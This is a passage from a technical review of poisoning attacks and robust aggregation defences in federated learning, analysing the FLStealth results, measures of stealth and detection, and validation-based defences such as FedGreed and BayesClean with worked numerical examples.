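| Trimmed mean | 3.263 million | 33 million |
| PCA Defence | 2.191 billion | 22 billion |

None of these single-run scores looks impossible for a model that averaged 342 billion without a defence. Garg and colleagues also observed that FLStealth and gradient ascent only rarely got past LFR completely, so the 42.478 probably doesn't describe a typical run. An operator using LFR might see no damage in most runs but end up with a useless model in a rare one.

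The training score covers only the last 10 rounds, so it also depends on when the malicious clients happen to take part. Tolpegin and colleagues measured the effect of this timing on classifiers under label flipping. When at least one malicious client took part in the final round, the model's recognition rate for the attacked class was 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The model recovered quickly once the malicious clients stopped taking part.

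A regression model whose error has reached the billions may not recover so easily. Honest clients took only six short training steps per round, which may be far too few to repair it. A collapse in round 12 could then still dominate all ten rounds that count. Per-round test losses would show whether this happened, but Garg and colleagues plotted them only for their targeted attack.

One run took 20 to 30 minutes on a single graphics card, so checking with a hundred runs of one combination would have taken only about two days. Even with the ten existing runs, a median or a count of failed runs would have been much more informative than the mean.

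### An error that should have stopped at 188

Garg and colleagues describe each output as lying between 0 and 1, and they multiplied it by the point's distance along the path to get a position in metres. If the outputs and the correct values both stayed between 0 and 1, the error in any coordinate could not exceed that distance.

The formula for the last five distances seems to contain a misprint. Taken literally, it puts the final point 1,355 metres down the road, which is absurd for a prediction from one image. Without the stray factor, the distances go up to 155 metres, and all 17 add up to 1,065 metres. With three coordinates per point, the loss could then be at most

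$$\frac{3 \times 1065}{17} \approx 188$$

Even the literal formula would give a maximum of only about 770. The range from 0 to 1 can't be quite right either, since points to the left and right of the car need sideways coordinates with opposite signs. A range from −1 to 1 would double the maximum to 376. No reading of the description allows a loss in the millions, so nothing can have enforced the range. (The loss also has to be in metres. If it compared the raw outputs in the stated range, it could never exceed 3, and the model scored 3.114 even without an attack.)

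A final layer that bounded the outputs would have removed the largest numbers in the table and made the means easier to interpret. With a maximum loss of 188, for example, LFR could reach a mean of 42.478 only if at least a fifth of the 100 test losses were well above normal. The predictor would still have been useless, since being wrong by 188 metres is as bad in practice as being wrong by 342 billion.

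It is less clear how the error got so large, and Garg and colleagues don't report which part of the network failed. Small changes can multiply across layers and rounds, as in the earlier example with three weights. Batch normalisation, which MobileNet-V3 uses in many layers, may also have contributed. During testing, these layers divide the values passing through them by a stored estimate of the values' usual spread. If poisoned training enlarged the values faster than the stored estimates could follow, the excess would grow with every such layer.

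### How many attackers meet in one round

The server draws 10 clients from 40, of which 4 are malicious. The chance of each outcome follows from counting the possible draws:

| Malicious clients in the round | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 44.4% |
| 2 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

So 4.2% of rounds have at least three malicious clients. That sounds negligible, but a run has 30 rounds, and the chance that at least one of them has three or more is

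$$1 - (1 - 0.042)^{30} \approx 72\%$$

This matters for the trimmed mean. It removed two clients at each end, so if three pushed a parameter in the same direction, at least one remained. As with the traffic forecasts that Zheng and Li attacked, the rule may have failed because of the random draw, not because the malicious updates were well disguised.

Another possibility is that the server ranked whole updates by length instead of treating each parameter separately. Garg and colleagues' description suggests this, since they write that the server ordered the clients' updates by magnitude and removed two clients from each end. If so, an FLStealth update of ordinary length would usually stay in, even if it were the only malicious one in the round. We could then infer little from the score of 3.263 million about the trimmed mean that other papers use.

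Garg and colleagues write that they favoured the defences by giving them the true number of malicious clients in the fleet. This did not favour Krum, because its condition $n > 2f + 2$ requires more than 10 clients in a round when $f$, the number of malicious clients to tolerate, is set to 4, and the server had only 10. Setting $f$ to 3 would have met the condition and still covered 99.8% of rounds. Multi-Krum has a stricter condition, which fails even for a single attacker when the server keeps six of ten models per round, as it did here.

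Despite these settings, both rules limited the damage far better than the trimmed mean, FLTrust, PCA Defence or LFR did. This fits poorly with the explanation from Garg and colleagues, who expected Krum, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and PCA Defence to fail because these methods look for dissimilar clients and FLStealth updates resemble honest ones. If Krum couldn't tell malicious models from honest ones, it would choose a malicious one in about one round in ten, or three times per run, and that model would become the global model with no honest models to dilute it. A score of 5.423 suggests either that Krum rejected most of the harmful models or that a single one does little lasting damage. If Krum did reject most of them, FLStealth was less stealthy than intended, at least once the global model had begun to deteriorate.

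FLTrust's result is also surprising, because its designers had reported good results even against attacks adapted to it, yet FLStealth, which was not adapted to it, produced a mean of 483.935. A single run with a score of 4,812 could account for that mean, but even one such run would be a serious failure for a rule that rescales every update to the length of the server's own. Garg and colleagues don't describe their implementation of FLTrust, so it may have lacked the rescaling step.

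The settings were generous to the three defences that use validation loss. Each removed four clients per round, and Garg and colleagues tested only a fleet with four malicious clients, so each defence could always remove enough clients to cover every malicious one. If eight of the 40 clients had been malicious, about 1.5% of rounds would have included five or more of them, and a run would have had about a 36% chance of at least one such round.

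### How LFR can remove the wrong clients

LFR failed even though it could remove all the attackers. Garg and colleagues traced this to rounds with at least two malicious clients whose updates partly cancel each other out. The combined model then looks acceptable, and removing only one of these clients' updates makes it worse.

A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose again that each client sends a single number. Eight honest clients send 0, which is the correct value, and two malicious clients send +10 and −8. The server averages the numbers, and its loss is the square of the average. It starts with an average of 0.2 and tries removing one client at a time:

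| Client removed | Average of the rest | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| An honest one | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| The one that sent +10 | −0.89 | 0.79 |
| The one that sent −8 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

Removing an honest client raises the loss the least, so LFR ranks the honest clients as the most harmful. If the server has to remove four clients, it removes four honest ones. The average of the remaining six is 2 / 6 = 0.33, and the loss is 0.11, almost three times the loss without any defence. Removing both malicious clients would have brought the loss to zero, but LFR only tests removing one client at a time.

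The original version of LFR scores all the clients once and removes the worst, while Garg and colleagues describe a version that removes clients one at a time. Both versions give the same result in this example, because after each removal another honest client is scored as the most harmful.

If the malicious clients had sent +10 and +8, LFR would have removed both. It also removes a lone attacker, whose update nobody else cancels. The failure therefore requires at least two malicious clients in a round, which happens in about a quarter of rounds, or nearly eight times in a 30-round run. Garg and colleagues saw the failure only rarely, so most pairs of malicious updates presumably don't cancel well enough. FLStealth clients work alone, so they can't cause it deliberately.

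Loss Defence removes both attackers in the same example, along with two honest clients. It tests each number separately and finds losses of 100 and 64 for the malicious clients and 0 for the honest ones. LossFusion would compare LFR's result, 0.11, with Loss Defence's, 0, and keep Loss Defence's. With shuffled models, it would keep LFR's instead.

LossFusion chooses between the finished LFR and Loss Defence models and can't combine their exclusions. If a round contained one malicious client that only LFR would catch and another that only Loss Defence would catch, each model would include a malicious client's update. Garg and colleagues' conclusion that an attack now has to get past both defences is right if all the attackers use the same method. The experiments never mixed attacks within a run, so they don't show how LossFusion would perform against attackers using different methods.

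Garg and colleagues also tested FLStealth with only one value of $\kappa$. A smaller value would weaken the attack but, as they note, improve its chances against Loss Defence. Testing several smaller values would have shown how much damage FLStealth can do without being stopped by that defence. The score of 3.025 shows only that Loss Defence stops FLStealth when the attack isn't tuned to get past it.

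The same paper also tests a targeted attack, the Off-Track Attack, in which malicious clients add a red square to 30% of their training images and bend the last five points of the correct path to the right. The attack left the training score close to normal under all six defences tested. Garg and colleagues concluded that it evaded all six, including LossFusion, because a model that predicts well on ordinary images also passes a test on ordinary images.

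## What "stealthy" has been taken to mean, and how to measure it

Researchers have called attacks stealthy because the malicious update is close to the honest ones, because a defence failed to stop the attack, or because the damaged model still seems to work. An attack can have any of these properties without the others. For example, FLStealth's score of 342 billion under plain averaging shows that the attack did enormous harm, but not whether its updates looked honest.

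### Five honest updates and three candidates

A model with two parameters is enough to show how the usual measures disagree. Five honest clients send the updates (1.0, 0.9), (1.2, 1.1), (0.8, 1.0), (1.1, 0.8) and (0.9, 1.2). Their mean is (1, 1), and the standard deviation is 0.141 in each coordinate. A malicious client considers three candidates:

| Measure | Honest updates | (−1, −1) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.85, 1.15) |
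|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.281 to 1.628 | 1.414 | 1.131 | 1.430 |
| Distance from the honest mean | 0.100 to 0.224 | 2.828 | 0.283 | 0.212 |
| Cosine similarity to the honest mean | 0.988 to 0.999 | −1 | 1 | 0.989 |
| Largest z-score, ignoring signs | 0.71 to 1.41 | 14.1 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

The table flatters the server, which doesn't know which updates are honest and so has to estimate the mean with the malicious update included.

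The simplest measure is the length of the update, $\lVert u \rVert$. The candidate (−1, −1) has the same length as the honest mean but points the opposite way, so a length test accepts an update that would undo the round's training. Many servers shorten long updates to a maximum length $M$ instead of rejecting them, by dividing each update by $\max(1, \lVert u \rVert / M)$. With $M = 1.5$, this shortens only the honest update (1.2, 1.1) and leaves (−1, −1) unchanged.

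The distance from the mean, $\lVert u - \bar{u} \rVert$, clearly separates (−1, −1) from the honest updates. It also separates (0.8, 0.8), which lies 0.283 from the mean, while no honest update lies further than 0.224. Krum instead scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours, using three neighbours when one of six clients is malicious. By this measure, (0.8, 0.8) has the third-best score of the six. The candidate (0.85, 1.15) scores 0.115, lower than the best honest score of 0.125, so Krum would select it as the result of the round.

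*PoiCGAN* (2026), which presents a targeted attack, scores stealth as the inverse of the distance between the poisoned and benign models, so halving the distance doubles the score. Measured from the honest mean, (0.85, 1.15) would score 4.7 and the honest (1.2, 1.1) would score 4.5. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how far honest updates usually lie from each other. The score would also favour FLStealth almost by construction.

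Cosine similarity, on which FLTrust bases its trust scores, ignores length. By this measure (0.8, 0.8) looks perfect, because it points exactly along the honest mean. Direction also becomes a poor guide late in training, when the average update shrinks towards zero and mostly noise remains. *Secure-CHG* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which an honest update and a malicious one that imitates random noise each have about a 50% chance of pointing away from the average. The five honest updates show the same thing if their mean shrinks to (0.01, 0.01) while their deviations stay the same. Three of the five then have a negative cosine similarity to the mean, and a server that gave such updates zero weight would discard most of its honest clients. (An attacker who sends pure noise may not do much harm, of course. The worry is that the test can no longer catch one who does more.)

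### One coordinate or one direction at a time

The z-score of coordinate $j$ counts how many standard deviations the update lies from the mean:

$$z_j = \frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

"A Little Is Enough" keeps the z-score moderate in every coordinate. In the example, (0.8, 0.8) has a z-score of −1.41 in both coordinates, which is no more extreme than the honest clients' values. No honest client is that low in both coordinates at once, but a test that checks each coordinate separately can't detect that.

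Principal component analysis (PCA), the basis of DnC, considers combinations of coordinates. It measures an update's position along the main direction of variation, $v$, as $v \cdot (u - \bar{u})$. This catches (−1, −1), which dominates the variation. The other candidates change the main direction without standing out along it. When (0.8, 0.8) joins the five honest updates, the main direction runs along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the furthest update is the honest (1.2, 1.1). When (0.85, 1.15) joins them instead, the main direction runs along the other diagonal, and the furthest update is the honest (1.1, 0.8). In both cases, a server that discarded the furthest update would discard an honest client's update.

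An attacker can also hide in the directions that the server discards. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) projects high-dimensional updates onto their two main directions and looks for clusters in the resulting plane. The paper also tests this defence against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker starts from an honest update, stays near the honest cluster in the plane, and adds a deviation at right angles to the plane, which hardly shows in the projection. With 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 94.67% under EnCAgg and at most 76.08% under the seven other rules.

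It's good that EnCAgg was tested against an attack designed to get past it, but the attack may have been weak. With 10% malicious clients, even plain averaging kept 95.47% accuracy. At 60%, the attack did far more harm to the other aggregation rules than to EnCAgg, but most of those rules need an honest majority. EnCAgg also requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest, an advantage most of the other rules lack.

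### The loss, and four million small shifts

Unlike these measures, a test on the server validation set takes into account what the model does with its parameters. In 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues had their attacker face both such a test and a distance test. Suppose the global model is at (0, 0), so that a client's update is also its model. Suppose also that the model predicts by adding its two parameters, and the correct answer is 2. The honest models then predict between 1.8 and 2.3, (0.8, 0.8) predicts 1.6, and (0.85, 1.15) is exactly right. If the model instead subtracts one parameter from the other and the correct answer is 0, (0.8, 0.8) is exactly right, and (0.85, 1.15) is off by 0.3, as are two of the honest models. So the same distance from the mean can be harmless or harmful, depending on the direction.

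With only two parameters, the attacker gains little from this. Suppose instead that the model sums four million parameters, each with an honest standard deviation of 0.141, and the attacker raises every one by 0.141. The attacker's update is then 0.141 × √4,000,000 ≈ 283 from the mean, no further than a typical honest update, as with "A Little Is Enough". But the honest deviations have random signs and mostly cancel in the sum, so an honest client's prediction is typically off by about 283 too. The attacker's shifts all have the same sign, so they add up to about 566,000, or 2,000 times as much.

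Averaging the attacker with nine honest clients doesn't remove the difference. The attacker still moves the prediction by about 57,000, while the honest deviations contribute about 85.

A real network doesn't simply add its parameters, and the harmful direction differs from image to image, so an attacker has to find shifts that do harm on many images at once. But the example shows why a validation test can catch what a distance test misses. When small shifts combine to change the predictions, the validation loss changes too. The test covers only the kinds of data in the server's validation set, so an update that spoiled predictions on snowy roads would pass if the set contained no snow.

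Having many parameters can also make an attack easier to detect. If the coordinates vary independently and follow a normal distribution, nearly all honest updates have a distance from the mean within a few tenths of 283. An attacker who moved each coordinate by 0.15, as (0.85, 1.15) does, would be at a distance of 300, far outside the honest range. One who moved each by 0.06 would be at 120, which is suspiciously close to the mean. Honest distances vary much more in practice, because cars have different data and network parameters don't vary independently. Still, a server with a good estimate of the honest distances could reject updates for being too close as well as too far.

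### Detection and false alarms

A suspicion score becomes a detector once the server picks a threshold. Two rates then describe it:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{malicious updates flagged}}{\text{all malicious updates}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{honest updates flagged}}{\text{all honest updates}}$$

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since a server that flags every client detects every attacker. Overall accuracy can also mislead. In a fleet like FLStealth's, where 4 of 40 cars are malicious, a detector that flags no cars still classifies 90% of them correctly. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore reports the false positive rate (another name for the false alarm rate) and the false negative rate (the share of malicious clients missed) alongside accuracy.

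Setting the threshold takes a lot of honest data. Suppose the server sets it at 0.224, the largest distance among the five honest updates. None of the five causes a false alarm, but the next honest update has roughly a one in six chance of exceeding the threshold and causing one.

Small false alarm rates also add up over rounds. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 0.025 for its detector under label flipping with unevenly distributed data. If that rate applied independently to every update in FLStealth's 30 rounds, about 6 of the 36 honest cars would trigger at least one false alarm. That would hardly matter if the server only left out the flagged update, but it would matter a great deal if the server banned the car. The detector also caught attacks whose loss function penalised distance from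 honest updates. Staying close in parameter space didn't help the attacker because the detector doesn't inspect the updates.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be used to compare attacks without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious update looks more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If suspicion is measured by distance from the honest mean, the update (0.8, 0.8) has an AUC of 1 because it lies further out than all five honest updates. The update (0.85, 1.15) lies further out than only two of them, so its AUC is 0.4.

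*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports this measure for targeted attacks in a different kind of federated learning, where participants hold different information about the same records and send the server intermediate representations (embeddings). Two of the attacks, BackSplitVFL and VILLAIN, limit how unusual their embeddings may be. The malicious embeddings were still easy to tell from benign ones, and the AUC approached 1 when the backdoor worked well. The stealthier attacks often didn't work. This result may not carry over to untargeted attacks on a trajectory predictor, but it's a good reason not to assume an attack is stealthy because the attacker's loss includes a stealth term.

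### Consistency over rounds

An update that looks normal in one round may stand out if a client sends it every round. Suppose the honest clients in the example draw fresh data from the same source each round, while the attacker always sends (0.85, 1.15). After ten rounds, a typical honest client's average update lies about 0.06 from the mean, because its deviations have partly cancelled, while the attacker's still lies 0.212 away. A test based on these averages would also flag an honest car that always drives on unusual roads, because its deviations don't cancel either.

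FLDetector uses a more elaborate version. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from how the global model has moved:

$$\hat{u}_i^{\,t} = u_i^{\,t-1} + H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}), \qquad s_i^{\,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1} \lVert \hat{u}_i^{\,t-r} - u_i^{\,t-r} \rVert$$

Here $H^t$ estimates from past rounds how updates change as the model changes, and $s_i^t$ is the client's average prediction error over the last $N$ rounds. *FedSECA* sets $N$ to 10. The server then checks whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it treats the clients with the higher scores as malicious.

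Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding FL Defenses* that such a method doesn't suit systems in which clients join only some rounds. In FLStealth's fleet, the chance that a given car joined both of two consecutive rounds was only one in 16. The cars also replaced their images every round, so even an honest car's next update would be hard to predict.

FLDetector flags clients whose updates are unpredictable, but updates that are too consistent can also reveal an attacker. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes a detector for its own attack, PoisonedFL, in which the fake clients never change the sign of any parameter in their updates. The detector counts how many signs each client flips from one round to the next, averages the count over recent rounds, and flags the group with the fewest flips. The attacker can respond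 by flipping a share of the signs at random and making those values small. The detector still finds the fake clients accurately when that share is small, so the attacker has to flip more signs to hide, which weakens the attack.

### Surviving a rule and evading a detector

A robust aggregation rule can limit an attack without identifying the attacker, and it can also fail without misclassifying a malicious update as honest. If (−1, −1) joins the five honest updates, a plain average moves from (1, 1) to (0.67, 0.67), even though the malicious update is easy to spot by inspection. The median moves only to (0.95, 0.95) and doesn't flag any client. The candidate (0.85, 1.15) would evade most of the tests above, but it moves the average only to (0.975, 1.025).

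The largest benchmark of 2025 shows the problem with treating survival as stealth. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 71.2% without an attack, 50.3% with random noise, 54.2% with reversed signs, 65.7% with Min-Max and 70.1% with "A Little Is Enough". Random noise lowered accuracy the most, so it would be the stealthiest of these attacks if survival were the test. The benchmark measures accuracy and attack success rate, so its results don't show how often a server could have identified the malicious clients.

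Garg and colleagues also inferred stealth this way. They distinguish robust aggregation from anomaly detection, which tries to identify misbehaving clients, but they tested only robust aggregation. They don't report a detection rate, a false alarm rate or the distances between malicious and honest updates.

Their experiments couldn't easily have produced a detection rate either. Four of the defences always removed four of the ten clients in a round, whether or not any were malicious. With one malicious client in an average round, even a defence that ranked the clients perfectly would remove three of the nine honest ones, a false alarm rate of one third. That may be acceptable for aggregation, where the remaining updates still produce a model, but it is too high for a system meant to identify malicious cars.

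### Visibility of the damage

The other meaning of stealth concerns the global model. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a backdoor attack on video classifiers, counts as stealthy if accuracy on clean data drops by less than 5% on average compared with the five rounds before the attack. Accuracy normally fluctuates by 2% to 3%, so the threshold is above that range. This test suits a backdoor, which is meant to leave ordinary predictions unchanged, but an untargeted attack is meant to make those predictions worse, so a larger drop in accuracy makes it both more successful and easier to notice.

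Judged by its training scores, FLStealth stays within the 5% limit only under Loss Defence and LossFusion, the two defences that stopped it. Anyone who tests a model whose loss has exploded would notice, as they would with the traffic forecasts that collapsed under the fake base stations. An untargeted attacker staying within 5% could add roughly 9 to 16 centimetres to the average displacement error of the FLStealth predictor. That might still matter when repeated across a fleet, but it's a very different threat from an error in the billions.

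Visible damage doesn't reveal who caused it, though. An operator who notices that the model has deteriorated can restore an earlier version, but the malicious car stays in the fleet if its updates looked normal. So stealthy updates can help an attacker even after the attack is discovered, and a server that tests every global model before sending it out still has reason to inspect the updates.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that researchers often infer stealth only from whether an attack gets past a given defence. They want attack studies to report the model's accuracy on its ordinary task and how much it fluctuates. For untargeted attacks, they report the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy loss over the last tenth of the rounds. This separates lasting damage from a brief dip, but it measures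 only the global model, so a paper that followed their advice would still need a separate measure for the updates.

### What a fair report would contain

To support a claim of stealth, a paper should report the damage at a fixed detection rate. The researchers would first train without an attacker and set the detector's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of honest updates. They would then strengthen the attack until the detector caught, say, 10% of the malicious updates, and report the damage at that point. Readers could then compare attacks at the same risk of detection.

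For FLStealth, this means a curve over $\kappa$ instead of one value. At $\kappa = 0$, with no attack, the detection rate should equal the false alarm rate, which is also a useful check on the code. As $\kappa$ grows, both the damage and the detection rate should rise, and the curve would show whether the attack can do real harm and stay hidden at any setting. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) treats the problem this way for centralised regression, with an attacker that can choose different trade-offs between effectiveness and low detectability.

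Papers should report the damage in metres, as average and final displacement error, because nobody can convert FLStealth's training score to either exactly. They should give the median, the spread and the number of failed runs alongside the mean. Ten runs are too few for an attack that rarely succeeds. If it makes one run in 20 fail, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten will fail. With 100 runs, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 1%. Results for individual clients would also help, since a fleet-wide average can hide a group of cars whose predictions have become much worse. Khan and colleagues found such results in only two of the 50 defence papers they reviewed.

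Attacks and defences should also be tested against opponents that adapt to them. About 40% of those papers tested their defence against simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels, and Khan and colleagues recommend attacks designed for the specific defence. An attack should likewise be tested against a server that knows how it works. For FLStealth, such a server could train its own malicious models at several values of $\kappa$ on its validation data, compare them with honest ones, and build a detector from the differences.

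None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 reports all of this. The vertical study comes closest on detection, with score distributions and AUC, and Chen and colleagues come closest on how damage varies over time. Neither covers trajectory prediction, so how much damage FLStealth can do at a given risk of detection is still unknown.

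## 2022 to 2026: defences that use validation loss, predictive uncertainty and client history

Garg and colleagues tested eight defences against FLStealth. Only Loss Defence and LossFusion, which both test models on the server validation set, kept the error close to normal. Other defences use validation data more flexibly, or use a model's predictive uncertainty or a client's behaviour in earlier rounds. None of their papers reports a test against FLStealth, so any claim here about how they would perform against it is inferred from their design.

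### Ranking clients by their loss

In *FedVal* (2023), the server uses its own validation data to score each client's model, then gives better-scoring models more weight in the average. FedVal appeared before FLStealth, and Garg and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, let the server decide in every round how many clients to use:

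1. The server measures the loss of each client's model on its validation set and ranks the models from best to worst.
2. It starts with the best model.
3. It averages in the next model on the list and measures the loss again. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the new average and repeats this step. Otherwise it stops, and the last average it kept becomes the global model.

Suppose each client sends a single number, the correct value is 0 and the loss is the square of the number. Four honest clients send 0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.7, and a malicious one sends 10. The server starts with 0.2, which has a loss of 0.04. Adding −0.4 gives an average of −0.1 and lowers the loss to 0.01, so the server keeps it. Adding 0.6 would raise the loss to 0.018, so the server stops at −0.1, which excludes the malicious client but also two honest ones. The average of all four honest values would have been −0.075,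 with a loss of only 0.006, but the server stops at the first addition that raises the loss.

Unlike Loss Defence, FedGreed doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. It guarantees that the new global model's loss on the server's data is no higher than that of the best single model in the round. Every round of the FLStealth experiments had at least six honest clients, so under FedGreed the attack could not have pushed the global model's loss on that data above that of the best honest client's model. Shuffled models, which got past Loss Defence, should do little harm because the server tests the average each time it adds a model. However, a shuffled model might end the selection early and exclude the honest clients ranked below it.

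All this depends on the server's data. In the experiments, the server had half of each dataset's standard test set, or 5,000 clean, labelled images covering all ten classes. Ten clients took part in every one of 50 rounds, and the attack began in round 10. With five malicious clients, the mean accuracies on Fashion-MNIST were:

| Attack | Honest data | FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
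| None | Moderately uneven | 88.8% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Label flipping | Moderately uneven | 86.6% | 54.0% | 45.2% |
| Random noise | Moderately uneven | 87.2% | 86.6% | 12.1% |
| None | Very uneven | 82.4% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| Label flipping | Very uneven | 72.4% | 43.8% | 51.8% |
| Random noise | Very uneven | 11.7% | 71.9% | 16.6% |

With eight malicious clients out of ten and moderately uneven data, FedGreed still reached 82.7% accuracy under label flipping, while Multi-Krum and the median fell below 2%. But in the last row of the table, it is barely better than guessing. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that the model of an honest client with very unusual data may do badly on the server's balanced test, so a model full of noise can rank above it. They call this vulnerability rare, but it also appeared on CIFAR-10, and on Fashion-MNIST with only three malicious clients. They mention a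 proof that the error stays bounded but omit it for brevity, and they concede that the bound becomes too loose to be useful when clients' data differ this much.

The server needs little extra computation. With ten clients, it measures at most 19 losses per round, ten for the single models and nine for the averages. Collecting the clean recordings would be the hard part for a fleet. Kritharakis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and only against label flipping and random noise. Neither attack is designed to keep validation loss low, so the results don't measure how much harm an attacker could do by sending a model just good enough to rank among the honest ones.

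### An attack with two objectives

A validation test checks a model without access to its training data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* instead studies the case where one party collects all the training examples and tries to remove the poisoned ones before fitting a model. The attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence, and can control up to 45% of the examples. The paper argues that this share is realistic when the data comes from many identical sensors, because one vulnerability would expose all of them.

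As in the 2018 attack on linear regression, the attacker moves the false examples to raise the fitted model's error on clean data. The difference is a second term for the risk of detection:

$$\max\; \alpha \cdot \text{damage} - (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{risk}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ mostly about staying hidden.

The choice of risk function is clever. If the attacker simply penalised distance from the correct line, the false examples would end up on the line and do nothing. The paper instead draws two lines parallel to the correct one, a standard deviation $\sigma$ of the clean data's errors above and below it, and multiplies the losses of the false examples with respect to the two lines. For a single example at distance $r$ from the correct line, this gives

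$$\text{risk} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

The risk is zero at a distance of $\sigma$, $0.25\sigma^4$ on the line and $16\sigma^4$ at $3\sigma$. The formula therefore assigns low risk to points near the two outer lines, although the paper describes it as penalising them. As a result, the false examples move towards places where an honest example with ordinary noise could be.

This helps explain the paper's finding that noise and uncertain predictions are central to such attacks. Suppose 30% of the training examples lie one standard deviation ($\sigma$) above the line, and their inputs are distributed like the rest. Least squares then moves the whole line up by $0.3\sigma$. If the sideways noise in a path's recorded positions has a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, the line shifts by 15 centimetres, compared with only 1.5 centimetres when the noise is 5 centimetres.

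The two terms can differ by orders of magnitude, in which case $\alpha$ is a poor guide to how much each one counts. In a small example, the false points jumped from obvious outliers at $\alpha = 1$ to ordinary-looking points at 0.6, then hardly changed down to 0.2. The paper therefore divides the risk by the highest value it reaches when the attacker ignores detection, and the damage by the model's error before the current batch of false points. With this scaling, the points moved gradually as $\alpha$ changed.

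### When the defence does more harm than the attack

The experiments used linear models and small neural networks on data about loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use. Each defence was scored by its gain, the percentage by which it lowered the poisoned model's test error. A negative gain means the defence raised the error.

Most defences had a negative gain against the stealthiest attacks ($\alpha = 0.1$). Even at $\alpha = 1$, some of them helped only when less than about 15% of the data was false. The defences included Huber regression; TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model and keeps the examples with the smallest errors; and SEVER, which looks for examples whose gradients stand out along a shared direction, much as DnC does with updates.

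A model that predicts one constant value shows how TRIM can backfire. Suppose the clean values are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so the correct prediction is their average, 0. An attacker adds four values of 0.8, which is well inside the clean range. Without a defence, the model predicts the average of all ten values, 0.32. TRIM, given the correct number of clean values, six, repeatedly keeps the six values closest to its current prediction and averages them. Starting from 0.32, it keeps 0.2, 0.6 and the attacker's four values, which average 0.67. The six values closest to 0.67 are 0.6, 1 and the attacker's four, which average 0.8, and the prediction stays there. TRIM has removed four clean values and none of the attacker's, making the error two and a half times as large as with no defence. It also ends at 0.8 if it starts from the six clean values.

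The false values are closer together than the clean ones. Once the false values have pulled the prediction towards them, the clean values on the far side look like the outliers. In a synthetic test where TRIM was given the true number of false points, it began to fail when they made up about 24% of the data.

The main experiments used a setting less favourable to the older defences, which removed 40% of the examples whether the attacker had contributed 45% of them or far fewer. The paper presents this as a strong defence, but when there is little poisoning it forces TRIM to discard a lot of clean data, which may explain some of the negative gains. However, a victim who doesn't know the attacker's share would also have to guess how much to remove.

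### BayesClean

The paper's own defence needs no such guess. BayesClean fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives not only a prediction $\mu$ for each example but also a standard deviation $s$ that says how far from $\mu$ the true value may plausibly lie:

$$s^2 = \text{noise in the data} + \text{uncertainty about the model at this input}$$

The server, or whoever holds the data, then proceeds as follows:

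1. It fits this model to all the data, false examples included, and learns the noise level from the data.
2. It accepts examples whose value lies within $0.5s$ of the prediction, flags those between $0.5s$ and $1.5s$ for inspection, and rejects the rest.
3. It fits the final model to the accepted examples. In the experiments, it rejected the flagged ones as well.

Normally $s$ shrinks or levels off as data accumulates. False examples that don't fit the clean pattern raise the estimated noise and widen the band, so the number of rejected examples adapts to the data. (As printed, the acceptance rule compares the size of the value with the size of $\mu + 0.5s$. For a prediction of −1 with $s = 1$, that would reject an example lying exactly on the prediction, so the experiments presumably used the distance from $\mu$, as the paper's description suggests.)

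In the example above, the average is 0.32 and the standard deviation is about 0.66, so the band runs from roughly 0 to 0.65. It excludes all four false values but also four clean ones. The two remaining values, 0.2 and 0.6, average 0.4, which is half of TRIM's error but slightly more than the error with no defence.

If honest errors follow a normal distribution, only 38% of them lie within half a standard deviation, so BayesClean's narrow band would discard over 60% of a clean dataset. A large dataset can lose this much and still be useful for training, but the examples most likely to be discarded are rare situations that the model predicts badly, and these may matter most for a driving model.

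BayesClean did better than most of the other defences once more than about 20% to 30% of the data was false, and was competitive with them when there was less. DUTI, an older method that uses a small trusted dataset to find suspicious examples, also did well except on the Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples, compared with at least 48 on the other datasets. The gains from the defences were smaller and more often negative for neural networks, even though the attacks did more damage there.

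### What carries over to model updates

Like TRIM, BayesClean needs the training examples, so a federated server can't use it directly. Applying the same calculation to the updates instead would be impractical, because BayesClean's uncertainty involves a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, which is 16 trillion entries for a network with four million parameters.

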